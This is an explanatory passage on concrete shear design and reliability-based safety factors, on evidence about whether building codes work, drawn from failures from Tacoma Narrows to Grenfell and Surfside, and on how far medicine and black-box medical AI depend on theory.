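The new formula also replaces the 2 with eight times the cube root of the steel ratio, which is the area of the lengthwise bars divided by b × d. The two versions agree when the steel ratio is about 1.6%. A slab with only 0.3% has a multiplier of 1.15, and if it is also 60 inches deep, the size factor reduces this to 0.62. Designers can then assume less than a third of the concrete strength they could before 2019. Beams with the minimum stirrups don't need the size factor, because stirrups prevent most of the loss of strength, and Kuchma and colleagues note that designers may still use the old formula for them.

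More than half a century passed between Kani's tests and the new formula. Northwestern's *After a 35-Year Push, Bažant's Size Effect Law Adopted* credits Bažant with arguing for the change inside ACI for 35 years. Researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States could not agree on the form of the equation. Very large tests were also rare. Only 4% of shear tests had an effective depth of more than about 39 inches. According to STRUCTURE magazine (2019), the problem became more urgent as engineers designed more tall buildings with thick slabs that carry the floors above.

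Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update* reports complaints about the change from companies that make concrete products such as buried vaults and tanks, because the size factor reduces the calculated strength of some of these products by 30% to 40%. For the Toronto slab, the 2019 formula predicts failure at 394 kilonewtons, little more than half of the actual load. Collins and colleagues call it safe but very conservative. Without an agreed theory or many tests, a committee has to choose between wasting concrete and risking a collapse, and in 2019 ACI chose a rule that wastes some concrete.

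### From one safety factor to several

Loads and materials vary, so codes would need a safety margin even if their formulas were perfect. Until the 1960s, American codes usually provided this margin with a single factor, as the boiler code had. A designer might keep the stress in a steel beam below 60% of the stress at which the steel begins to stretch permanently, which gives a safety factor of 5/3. Committees chose the factor from experience, and Bruce Ellingwood, who later led the effort to replace this method, writes in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* that nobody knew what risk of failure it implied. He thinks this approach worked as long as technology changed slowly enough for engineers to learn from their mistakes.

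Modern codes use separate factors for loads and for strength. The dead load is the weight of the structure itself, which engineers can estimate well. The live load is the weight of people, furniture and other things that come and go, which is much less predictable. For an ordinary floor, the designer usually has to satisfy

φ × strength ≥ 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load

If the dead load is very large compared with the live load, engineers design for 1.4 times the dead load instead. The strength factor φ allows for weak materials, inaccurate formulas and the consequences of failure. In the concrete code, φ is normally 0.9 for bending failures, which give warning, and 0.75 for shear failures, which often do not.

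Suppose the dead load and live load each put 10,000 pounds of shear on the 12-inch-wide beam from the earlier example. The designer must raise these to 12,000 and 16,000 pounds and divide the 28,000-pound total by 0.75, so the beam needs a calculated strength of about 37,300 pounds. Under the old formula, the concrete supplies 30,400 pounds of that, and stirrups must supply the rest. The actual shear is 20,000 pounds, or 54% of the calculated strength.

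These factors would not have prevented the failure of a slab like the one in Toronto if its designer had used the full strength that the 2014 rules allowed. The Toronto slab failed when the shear force in it, including the force from its own weight, was only 38% of the strength those rules gave.

### The reliability index

Engineers choose the factors by calculating how likely a member is to fail. They treat its strength and its load as uncertain quantities, each with a mean and a standard deviation, and the member fails if the load exceeds the strength. The reliability index is the average gap between the two, divided by the standard deviation of that gap:

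β = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(SD of strength² + SD of load²)

For example, suppose a beam's strength averages 150 with a standard deviation of 15, and its load averages 90 with a standard deviation of 13. The average gap is 60, and its standard deviation is √(225 + 169), or 19.8. The index is 60 ÷ 19.8, or 3.02. If strength and load are both normally distributed, the probability of failure is about 1 in 800.

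The average strength in this example is 5/3 of the average load, the same ratio as the old steel factor. Doubling both standard deviations would not change that ratio, so the old method could not distinguish between the two beams. But the index would fall to 1.51, and the probability of failure would rise to about 1 in 15.

A designer can make a beam safer either by making it stronger or by making its strength more predictable. Raising the mean strength from 150 to 160 reduces the probability of failure to about 1 in 4,800. Keeping the mean at 150 but cutting the standard deviation from 15 to 10 reduces it to about 1 in 7,900. Better quality control or a more accurate formula can therefore reduce the risk of failure as much as extra steel.

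| Reliability index | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 6 |
| 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 |

In *Reliability Evaluation of ACI 318 Strength Reduction Factor for One-Way Shear* (2024), Aguilar, Popok and colleagues at Auburn University calculated the index for the shear rules before and after the 2019 change. They simulated at least 500,000 cases for each design, randomly drawing the beam's concrete strength, steel strength and dimensions from measured data, along with the error in the shear formula. In 4,016 of the tests behind that data, concrete sold as 3,000 psi had an average strength of 4,000 psi, which is another hidden margin.

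Under the 2014 rules, slabs with an effective depth of 45 inches and no stirrups had an index between 0 and 1, which means a probability of failure between one in two and one in six. Aguilar and colleagues call this index "dangerously low". Under the 2019 rules, the index for common designs is 3.5 for slabs up to 10 inches and 3.3 for those up to 33 inches. Deeper slabs still fall below 3. Researchers have tested so few of them that the formula's error is very uncertain. Raising their index to 3 would require lowering φ from 0.75 to 0.60 or less.

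### Taking the target from past practice

An engineer who can calculate the index still has to decide how high it should be. In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood and three other specialists met at the National Bureau of Standards, the government laboratory now called NIST, to choose load factors that would work for steel, concrete, wood and masonry. Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues published the results in 1980 in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*.

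The researchers gathered statistics on loads and strengths and calculated the reliability index for members designed under the existing codes. Most of those structures had performed well, so the researchers used these indices, rather than a theory of how much risk people should accept, as a guide to the target. They then looked for load factors that would bring new designs close to it. Engineers call this calibration. The national standard for loads, now published by the American Society of Civil Engineers as ASCE 7, adopted the new factors in 1982.

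Calibration lets a committee keep a level of safety that people already accept, but the committee has to decide which past designs count as acceptable. Aguilar and colleagues thought the ideal reliability index for beams in shear would be 4.0, above the 3.5 that earlier committees had used for bending, because shear failure is sudden. But many beams designed under the old rules had an index of only about 3, and engineers had not reported trouble with them, so the group set the target at 3.0. For thick slabs, they judged the existing indices too low to use as a target.

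Engineers had not reported many collapses of thick slabs either, although a failure rate of one in six would have been hard to miss. Probably few designers had used all the strength that the code allowed, and a good record is evidence for a rule only if people have built close to its limit. The designers of the Wilshire Grand tower in Los Angeles, for example, allowed for the size effect in its 17-foot-9-inch-thick foundation even though the code did not require it.

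### The current targets

ASCE 7-22, the 2022 edition, states its targets openly. These are its main figures for loads other than earthquakes:

| Building | Type of failure | Target index over 50 years | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gradual | 3.0 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Ordinary | Sudden, or likely to spread | 3.5 | 5 in 1,000,000 |
| Large public venues and similar | Gradual | 3.25 | 1.25 in 100,000 |
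| Hospitals and other essential buildings | Gradual | 3.5 | 5 in 1,000,000 |

These figures are for the failure of a single member, such as a beam, not the collapse of the whole building. Calibrated targets can also differ from general ones, as with the shear target of 3.0, which is below the 3.5 that ASCE 7 gives for sudden failures in ordinary buildings. For earthquakes, the standard's target is instead a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 2 in 10,000 a year, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?*.

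The 2022 edition also changed the snow loads to meet these targets. Designers used to take the snow load expected once in 50 years and multiply it by 1.6, a factor that Ellingwood's group had derived from records at eight places. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* explains that this gave uneven protection. Minneapolis gets heavy snow almost every winter, so its worst winter is not much worse than a normal one. Baltimore usually gets little snow, but an occasional storm can bring far more.

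Researchers therefore calculated the load needed to reach the target index at nearly 8,000 measurement sites. In Baltimore, the design load on the ground rose from 40 pounds per square foot (including the 1.6 factor) to 60. The total cost of two metal buildings that the engineers priced rose by about 1%. Baltimore County had already raised its minimum roof load because local officials considered the national figure too low.

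## How well do building codes work, and which failures do they miss?

Researchers test whether building codes reduce damage by comparing buildings constructed under different rules that went through the same storms or earthquakes.

### Florida before and after its statewide code

In 1992 Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes, damaged four times as many and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. The wreckage showed that Florida's builders had used inadequate methods for decades. The state responded with a strict code for all new homes, which became law in 2001.

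Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used ten years of insurance payments to compare wind losses on homes built under the code with losses on older homes. They estimate that the code reduced losses by up to 72%. Each extra dollar spent on construction saved about $6, and the savings covered the extra cost in about eight years. Another version of the paper gives $5 and ten years.

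If a home saves the same amount every year, a 6-to-1 ratio of savings to cost and an eight-year payback imply about 48 years of undiscounted savings. Discounting them at 3% a year would reduce the ratio to about 3 to 1, so the code would still save more than it costs.

These comparisons are open to confounding because homes were not assigned to the code at random. Homes built under the code were newer, and Florida's worst storms of that decade came in 2004 and 2005, when these homes were at most four years old and their roofs had hardly begun to wear. New homes may also stand in less exposed places than old ones. On the other hand, weak old houses had often fallen in earlier storms, so the old houses still standing were probably sturdier than average, which would make the code look less effective than it is.

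Losses were also somewhat smaller where officials enforced the code more thoroughly, a pattern that the age of the homes can't easily explain. The code itself had a much larger effect than differences in enforcement.

### Houses of different ages in one Japanese town

In April 2016 two earthquakes a little over a day apart shook the town of Mashiki, in southern Japan, at the highest level on the Japanese intensity scale. The Architectural Institute of Japan then surveyed the wooden houses in the town centre. Japan had tightened its rules for such houses in 1981 and again in 2000.

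| When built | Houses surveyed | Collapsed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 1981 | 759 | 214 | 28.2% |
| June 1981 to May 2000 | 877 | 76 | 8.7% |
| After May 2000 | 319 | 7 | 2.2% |

All these houses stood in one small area, so differences in shaking matter less than differences in wind do in Florida. Age could still explain some of the difference, because damp and termites weaken old timber. But many of the collapsed houses from the middle period lacked the metal joints that the 2000 rules specified, which suggests that the rules account for much of the difference.

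### What eleven dollars for one dollar means

The National Institute of Building Sciences (2019), chartered by the US Congress, estimated that adopting the latest building codes saves $11 for every $1 invested and adds about 1% to construction costs. Building Enclosure's *Study on Mitigation Finds that Updated Codes Save Lives* (2019) reports estimated savings per $1 of $12 for earthquakes, $10 for hurricanes and $6 for floods.

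These figures compare places with updated codes to places still using codes from the 1990s, according to ENR's *Adopting latest codes helps mitigate natural hazards, study says* (2019). They therefore measure the value of keeping a code up to date, and the value of having any code at all could be much greater.

Keith Porter's team at the institute calculated the savings by modelling future disasters, whereas Simmons and colleagues used actual insurance payments. A model can cover rare earthquakes that have not happened yet, but it includes only the kinds of damage that engineers already know how to predict. The International Code Council, whose codes the study recommends, was also one of its sponsors. The Florida and Mashiki results are more convincing evidence that codes work, even though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

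### Tacoma Narrows and a forgotten danger

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had allowed for the steady sideways push of a much stronger wind, but he had not considered the way the bridge failed. Building codes do not cover bridges, but bridge engineers also rely on accepted methods, and investigators concluded that Moisseiff had followed them.

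Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* describes how far the Tacoma Narrows Bridge departed from earlier bridges. Its main span was 72 times as long as the deck was wide, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge in New York. The deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 in New York. Wind can twist such a light, flexible deck. The twisting changes the airflow around the deck, and above a certain wind speed the air pushes the deck further in the direction it is already moving, so each swing is larger than the last.

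A larger safety factor for steady wind would have done little to prevent this, because a safety factor only increases the loads the designer has already considered.

Earlier engineers knew that wind could destroy suspension bridges, as it had done since 1818. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, used stiffening trusses and diagonal cables to keep his decks steady. These worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind-driven motion and gradually left them out. Several bridges built in the 1930s moved noticeably in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge, between New York and Canada, moved violently enough to be at risk. Washington State later rebuilt the Tacoma bridge with stiffening trusses, and engineers began testing models of long bridges in wind tunnels.

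### Do bridge types fail every thirty years?

In 1977 the British engineer Paul Sibly and his doctoral supervisor, A. C. Walker, argued that the Tacoma Narrows collapse was part of a pattern. They studied 143 structural accidents and picked out bridge types that engineers had used successfully until one failed dramatically.

| Year | Bridge | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron beams twisted sideways |
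| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Bracing too weak for the wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Members in compression buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, US | The deck's own motion in the wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Thin steel plates buckled |

The two collapses of 1970 happened during construction and killed 39 people, as Firth, in *Learning from history*, recounts.

Sibly and Walker thought that in each case engineers had started with small bridges and built larger ones as their confidence grew. A factor that hardly mattered in the early bridges became decisive in the large ones, and by then engineers had forgotten the limits within which their methods were valid. The cause was therefore "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", not a failure to follow accepted rules. The official who approved the Dee bridge in 1846 did so largely because so many similar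 bridges seemed to be working, even though he disliked its design.

The failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that this might be how long it takes one generation of engineers to lose touch with the knowledge of the last, but they offered the timing only as a point for discussion. In the early 1990s Henry Petroski, a civil engineer at Duke University, used the pattern to suggest that a major bridge failure might occur around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers.

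No completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed when Petroski reviewed the forecast in American Scientist (2004). He instead counted two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed so much under pedestrians in 1999 and 2000 that the authorities closed them. Neither fell, so he was using a looser definition of failure than Sibly and Walker had. After a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that it might still be within the forecast's range. According to Brady, he later excluded it because the cause was undersized steel plates, which did not involve a new type of behaviour. A theory is hard to disprove when cases can be included or excluded this freely.

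The list also leaves out bridge types that engineers stretched without disaster, so it doesn't show how often stretching leads to failure. The Tay bridge barely fits the pattern, because its spans were no longer than others of the time and the president of the court of inquiry blamed bad design, construction and maintenance.

Sibly and Walker's explanation has held up better than the timing they proposed. People walking push a bridge slightly sideways as well as down, which had hardly mattered in earlier footbridges. On the new ones, pedestrians responded to a slight sway by falling into step to keep their balance, which made the sway worse. Before the Solferino opened, its builders tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat, but it still swayed under the opening-day crowd. The loss of shear strength in deep concrete beams is a similar problem, negligible in small beams and severe in large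 ones.

### The welded joints that cracked at Northridge

Designers of steel frames in earthquake zones want the beams to bend without breaking, so that they absorb the energy of the shaking. This requires the joints between beams and columns to hold. In tests at the University of California, Berkeley, around 1970, researchers bent sample joints back and forth, using beams 18 or 24 inches deep, and many performed well. In 1988 the Uniform Building Code, which western states used, accepted this type of joint as standard, with the top and bottom of the beam welded to the column and the middle bolted. Designers could then use it without testing it themselves.

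By then designers were putting fewer but larger frames in each building, often with beams 36 inches deep. In 1993 researchers at the University of Texas reported that several joints of this type had broken early in their tests.

The Northridge earthquake hit Los Angeles on 17 January 1994. Inspectors later found cracked joints in more than 100 steel-framed buildings, some of them new. None of these buildings collapsed, and many looked undamaged until inspectors removed the fireproofing.

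Code officials withdrew the standard joint within months, and the federal government paid for a six-year research programme. Researchers found that the weld metal was brittle and that strips of steel left under the welds created notches where cracks could start. The beams were often stronger than specified, which put more force on the welds than designers expected. The old tests had covered too few sizes and materials to show how these weaknesses combined in large joints.

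American standards now list approved joints, with limits on beam size. To qualify a joint that isn't on the list, engineers must bend at least two specimens as far as they would bend if each storey leaned sideways by 4% of its height. At that point, the joint must still carry at least 80% of the beam's bending strength. The test beam must be at least 90% as deep as the one in the building, so a test on a 24-inch beam can no longer justify a 36-inch one. These limits directly address the problem Sibly and Walker described, because they define how far designers may go beyond the tests.

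### Ronan Point and the loss of a wall

Ronan Point was a new 22-storey block of flats in east London, built from stacked, factory-made concrete panels. On 16 May 1968 a tenant on the 18th floor lit a match for her stove and set off a gas explosion. It pushed out a wall panel that supported the flats above. Those flats fell, and their weight brought down the whole corner of the building. The tenant survived, but four other people died.

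The blast was not unusually strong for a gas explosion. British regulations did not require designers to consider what would happen if a building lost a wall. The panels held together mainly through their own weight and friction, which was enough for ordinary loads.

In 1970 the government required designers of buildings with five or more storeys to limit the damage from losing one structural member. They could either show that only a small area would collapse if any one wall or column were removed, or make that member strong enough to withstand a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre (about 5 psi). In 2004 the government extended rules against disproportionate collapse, meaning collapse out of proportion to its cause, to buildings of all heights.

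A designer who removes a wall in a calculation doesn't have to predict whether gas, a lorry or a bomb will destroy the real one, so the rule can protect people from causes that nobody has listed. It helps only if the initial damage is about as large as the rule assumes.

### Grenfell Tower

Unlike Ronan Point's designers, the companies that refurbished Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London, had rules to follow, but the rules were ambiguous. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the tower's new cladding, the outer layer of its walls, and killed 72 people.

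English law required external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. The government's guidance on meeting this requirement, Approved Document B, specified a surface rating called Class 0, which depended largely on how flames spread over the face of a panel. The panels on Grenfell Tower had thin aluminium faces around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Such a panel could have a good surface rating and still feed a fire. The guidance also restricted combustible "filler material" in tall buildings, but people in the industry disagreed about whether this included the core of a panel.

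The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the government had known about the danger for years. In a government-funded test in 2001, panels of this kind had burned violently, but officials neither published the results nor tightened the guidance. The inquiry also blamed manufacturers for "systematic dishonesty". Celotex made most of the insulation behind the panels. After the insulation failed a large fire test, Celotex repeated the test with fire-resistant boards added near the temperature sensors and left the boards out of its description of the test. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed results showing that they burned much worse when folded into the box shape used at Grenfell than when riveted flat.

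The tests were unreliable evidence for builders because the manufacturers controlled what was tested and which results other people saw. The manufacturers also paid fees to the private bodies that tested and certified their products.

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres high. It also set up a Building Safety Regulator for high-rise housing, which became independent of the workplace safety agency in January 2026. The inquiry made 58 recommendations. Gowling WLG's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2* (2026) explains that the first was to create a single construction regulator, because no existing body had a view of the whole system.

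The government accepted this proposal in February 2025 but declined to let the new regulator test or certify products. It argued that a regulator that checks the quality of tests should not also carry them out. Private companies will therefore keep doing this work, according to Inside Housing's *Government to introduce construction regulator*. This avoids one conflict of interest but leaves the one that Celotex and Arconic exploited, unless the new regulator can force companies to disclose all their results.

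The February 2026 white paper includes such a power. Ministers also want every construction product to meet a safety requirement, since existing rules cover only about a third of them, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Government cracks down on unsafe and unregulated building products*. By then the authorities had completed 12 of the 58 recommendations. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) reports that construction products still had no single regulator in late November. A bill published in October would create a register of residential blocks between 11 and 18 metres high, according to Macfarlanes' *Building Safety* (2026).

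### Türkiye's unenforced rules

On 6 February 2023 two earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and about 7.5 struck southern Türkiye and northern Syria. They killed more than 53,000 people in Türkiye alone, most of them in collapsed buildings. Türkiye had modern earthquake rules, updated in 1998, 2007 and 2018, but builders often ignored them. Investigators found weak concrete, smooth steel bars where the rules required ribbed ones, and columns with too few ties to hold them together.

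In Turkey, private firms inspected new buildings, and until 2019 builders could choose the firm that inspected their work. Governments had also granted amnesties that let owners register illegal buildings for a fee. The Istanbul head of the city planners' professional body estimated that up to 75,000 buildings in the earthquake zone had received amnesties.

The shaking in parts of Antakya, one of the worst-hit cities, was stronger than the rules had assumed, so some buildings might have failed even if their builders had complied. The effects of strong shaking and non-compliance are hard to separate. For example, the town of Erzin reported no deaths and no collapsed buildings, and its mayor credited his refusal to allow illegal construction, but geologists pointed out that Erzin also stands on firmer ground than Antakya.

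### Champlain Towers South

On 24 June 2021 most of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, Florida, collapsed without any obvious trigger, killing 98 people. NIST's technical findings, released in June 2026, involve several of the problems above (NIST, 2026).

NIST's *Video Transcript* (2026) traces the collapse to the concrete pool deck, which rested directly on columns in the garage. About three weeks before the collapse, the deck broke around one of these columns, as if the column had punched through it. A second connection failed about a week before the collapse. The rest of the deck held up the damaged parts until 24 June, when the other connections failed one after another. The falling deck tore concrete out of two joints at the base of the tower.

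An engineering firm hired by NIST checked the original design against the codes of the day and found that in some places the deck had less than half the required strength. The builders weakened it further by placing the upper steel bars about 2 inches below the surface instead of three-quarters of an inch. In a slab whose steel should have had an effective depth of 8 inches, that mistake removes about 16% of the depth and reduces the strength by at least the same percentage. The drawings called for at least a quarter of the upper bars near each column, or four out of 16, to pass over the column, but in one place NIST found only two.

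NIST considers the departures from the codes severe and widespread, but it also blames limitations in the codes themselves. Heavy planters and new paving later added weight to the deck. The investigators think corrosion of the steel most likely eliminated the remaining safety margin. They tested full-scale copies of the connections, some with deliberately corroded steel, and confirmed that moderate corrosion can significantly weaken such connections.

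The western part of the tower survived because the falling floors tore away from a concrete wall on one side, and elsewhere the slabs snapped before they could pull down the next columns. The middle and eastern parts had no comparable protection from progressive collapse. The tower dated from 1981, eight years before the American concrete standard began requiring some of the lower steel bars in such slabs to run through the columns, so that a slab that breaks around a column can hang from the bars.

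Residents and staff saw signs of the first failures. A planter cracked, and a gate beside it jammed because the deck had dropped by up to half an inch. Two weeks later the drop was about an inch, and water was running down all four sides of a garage column. An engineer had reported major damage to the concrete below the pool deck in 2018, but the owners had not started the main repairs. Local rules required the building's first structural recertification at 40 years, the age it reached in 2021. In 2022 Florida began requiring condominium buildings of three or more storeys to have a first inspection by the time they are 30 years old. NIST will recommend changes to the codes in its final report.

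## How much theory do trials, reporting and codes still depend on?

Because people have long used drugs and buildings safely without full explanations, some writers think explanation is optional. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a careful case for this in 2019, writing about AI systems that diagnose disease or predict which patients will die. Critics wanted doctors to avoid many of these systems because they are black boxes, meaning that even their designers cannot say how they reach a particular answer.

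London's argument has five steps:

1. Medicine relies on treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors are still unsure why lithium steadies mood, for example.
2. Theories about why treatments work have often been wrong, and doctors who trusted them have harmed patients.
3. Good evidence of accuracy or benefit is therefore what justifies using a treatment.
4. Black-box systems are opaque in much the same way as these treatments.
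5. So hospitals and regulators should not make explainability a general requirement.

One of London's examples of a wrong theory is radical mastectomy. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, because they believed taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Randomized trials eventually showed that women survived just as long after smaller operations. London applies the same lesson to AI, arguing that if a simple, explainable system is less accurate than a black box, using it will give some patients the wrong diagnosis. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

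He still wants developers to name the tasks for which they have tested a system, much as a drug has indications, to compare it with current care in trials that measure patients' outcomes, and to keep checking it in use. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where he thinks theory is good enough for experts to justify their decisions. But the formulas for shear in concrete are fitted to test results, which suggests that engineers are more like doctors than he allows and strengthens his case.

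### The patients with asthma

London also discusses an awkward case for his view. In the 1990s researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home as low-risk patients would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and decided not to use the network.

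More testing on the same kind of records would not have exposed the problem, because the predictions were correct for patients who received the usual care. London replies that the records could support only that sort of prediction, and that a hospital should test a system for the decision it will make. He is right, but a trial that sent patients home on the network's advice would have revealed the flaw when people with asthma died, whereas doctors who could read the simpler model found it without harming anyone.

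### Accurate systems that doctors ignore

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that the comparison with drugs whose mechanisms are unexplained is a powerful argument against banning black-box AI. But they deny that it shows which system to choose when an interpretable one, whose workings a person can follow, is also available.

Their main objection is that an accurate answer helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it sensibly. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it make a mistake or when they cannot see how it works. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If a black box is right 95% of the time but they follow it in only half of cases, they are right in 87.5%. If an interpretable system is right 90% of the time and they follow it in nine cases out of ten, they are right in 89%, so the less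 accurate system does more good.

Some doctors also care less about accuracy than London assumes. In one study, a user of a tool that marks suspicious areas on tissue images said it did not have to be very accurate, because the pathologist would look at those areas anyway. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that there is usually a trade-off, arguing that simple models do about as well as complex ones on data with meaningful variables, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

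If Rudin is right, the dispute largely disappears for medical records, though there is less evidence for images. The objection about benefit is close to London's view, because he also wanted trials that measure patients' outcomes. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to one system or the other and see whose patients do better. The two sides mainly disagree about what to prefer before anyone has run that trial.

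### Carrying a result to other patients

London's argument is strongest for the patients in a trial. Nancy Cartwright argues that a good trial shows only that a drug worked somewhere, for some of the people who took it. A doctor elsewhere also needs to know what other conditions the drug needs to work.

Suppose a drug adds b points to the health score of anyone who has a certain trait and does nothing for everyone else. If a share s of the patients have the trait, the average effect in the trial is b × s. The researchers learn this average but not b or s, and they may not know that the trait exists. In a population where the trait is half as common, the average benefit will be half as large.

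Clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, does nothing until liver enzymes, chiefly CYP2C19, convert it into its active form. According to its American label, about 2% of white patients and 14% of Chinese patients convert it poorly. A trial in white patients would barely show the problem, and a doctor in Shanghai who relied on that trial alone would have no reason to expect it. The label has carried a boxed warning since 2010, which the FDA could justify because researchers knew about the enzyme.

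Jeremy Howick and two colleagues have objected that doctors often know too little about mechanisms to use them in this way. Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, described how the reasoning could become circular. To check that a mechanism works the same way in a new group, researchers must study that group, and if they can do that, they might as well test the drug there. Steel thinks they can often avoid this problem by checking only the steps in the mechanism where the groups are likely to differ, which for clopidogrel meant measuring one enzyme.

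### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson went further in 2007, arguing that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires two kinds of evidence. Philosophers now call this the Russo-Williamson thesis. The first kind is evidence of difference-making, meaning that the effect becomes more or less common when the cause is present, and the second is evidence of a mechanism that links the two. Confounding or chance can produce a difference without any causal link, and a real mechanism can bring no overall benefit if something else outweighs it, as with the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats.

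A 2001 trial illustrates how doctors rely on theory when they interpret trial results. Leonard Leibovici, an Israeli doctor, took the records of 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections four to ten years earlier, divided them at random and had someone pray for one group. That group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. The BMJ published the result in its Christmas issue. Doctors had no idea how a prayer could shorten a fever that had ended years before, so they put the result down to chance and did not adopt the practice.

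That was reasonable because the reliability of a positive result depends on how many of the tested treatments work. Suppose trials give a positive result for 80% of treatments that work and 5% of those that don't. If 100 out of 1,000 proposed treatments work, the trials will pick out 80 of them along with 45 useless ones, so about 64% of the positive results are correct. If only one in 1,000 works, fewer than 2% are correct. Researchers use theory to decide which treatments are plausible enough to test, and this affects how likely a positive result is to be correct.

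The usual objection to requiring a known mechanism is that doctors would have lost useful treatments by waiting for one. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell from more than one in ten mothers that spring to about one in fifty. Many doctors rejected his findings, partly because his explanation did not fit their theories of disease. The FDA does not require a known mechanism, and it approved modafinil without one.

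Williamson and others reply that researchers need evidence that some mechanism exists, but don't need to know its details. A large, well-run trial can supply this evidence by itself, because once chance and confounding are unlikely, some causal process must explain the difference. This makes the thesis easier to defend but much less demanding, and modafinil easily meets it. The thesis matters more when good trials are impossible. Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so the finding that tobacco tar gave mice tumours added to the evidence from smokers, although critics of the thesis think that evidence was already enough.

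### The theory inside a drug trial

A trial also depends on theory before the first volunteer takes a dose. Researchers assume that effects grow with dose, so they look for the highest dose that does animals no harm and convert it to a human dose. The FDA's standard method adjusts for body size and then divides by at least ten.

That method can fail badly. In March 2006 researchers at a London hospital gave six healthy volunteers TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by about 3.1, FDA's conversion for this species, and then by the safety factor of ten gives a starting dose of 1.6 mg per kilogram. The researchers started more cautiously, at 0.1 mg. Within hours all six volunteers were critically ill with organ failure, though they survived. Scientists later found that the same type of immune cell in the monkeys lacked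 the receptor that the antibody activates. Calculations also showed that the first dose would have occupied about 90% of those receptors in the volunteers. In 2007 European regulators advised companies with high-risk drugs to consider starting from the smallest dose expected to have any effect. Companies can estimate that dose only if they know something about the drug's mechanism.

Theory can also expose harms too rare for a trial to detect. The allergy drug terfenadine blocked hERG, a channel that heart cells use to recharge between beats. Blocking it lengthens the QT interval on a heart tracing and can set off a deadly rhythm. Most patients were safe because a liver enzyme broke down the drug before much reached the heart, but some antibiotics and antifungals block that enzyme. Terfenadine left the American market in 1998.

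Since 2005, companies have normally tested new drugs on the hERG potassium channel in the laboratory and then measured the QT interval in volunteers. Regulators become concerned unless the company can rule out an average increase of 10 milliseconds. Researchers can measure the QT interval in a few dozen people, but if a drug caused a deadly heart rhythm in one patient in 50,000, they would need to treat 150,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

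The test also raises false alarms. Verapamil, an old heart drug, blocks the hERG channel but rarely causes the arrhythmia, because it also blocks a calcium channel. A company that screened new drugs on hERG alone might abandon a useful one. That mistake would do less harm than the one cardiologists made with extra heartbeats.

Analysts who read adverse-event reports need some pharmacology too. Under the World Health Organization's scale for judging individual cases, the link between a drug and a harm is "certain" only if, among other things, the timing is plausible and the patient's response to stopping the drug makes pharmacological sense. The amount of amiodarone, another heart drug, in the body takes about two months to fall by half. An analyst who did not know this might rule it out as the cause because a patient was no better a week after stopping.

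### Designing a beam without knowing the forces in it

Structural engineers rely on the lower-bound theorem, which lets them design a structure without knowing the real forces inside it. The theorem applies to ductile structures, whose parts can stretch or bend a long way without losing strength. Such a structure will not collapse under a given load if the designer can find any set of internal forces that balances the load and nowhere exceeds the strength of the parts, though the real forces may be quite different. Aleksei Gvozdev proved a version in the Soviet Union in the 1930s, and Daniel Drucker, Herbert Greenberg and William Prager proved it independently in the United States around 1950.

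Suppose a 20-foot beam is built into a wall at each end and carries 2,000 pounds per foot. By the laws of statics, the bending at each end plus the bending in the middle must equal 2,000 × 20² ÷ 8, or 100,000 foot-pounds. If the walls were perfectly rigid, each end would take 66,700 and the middle 33,300. If the walls turn slightly, the ends take less and the middle takes more, but the designer cannot know by how much. Under the theorem, she can make each end and the middle strong enough for 50,000 without knowing the actual split.

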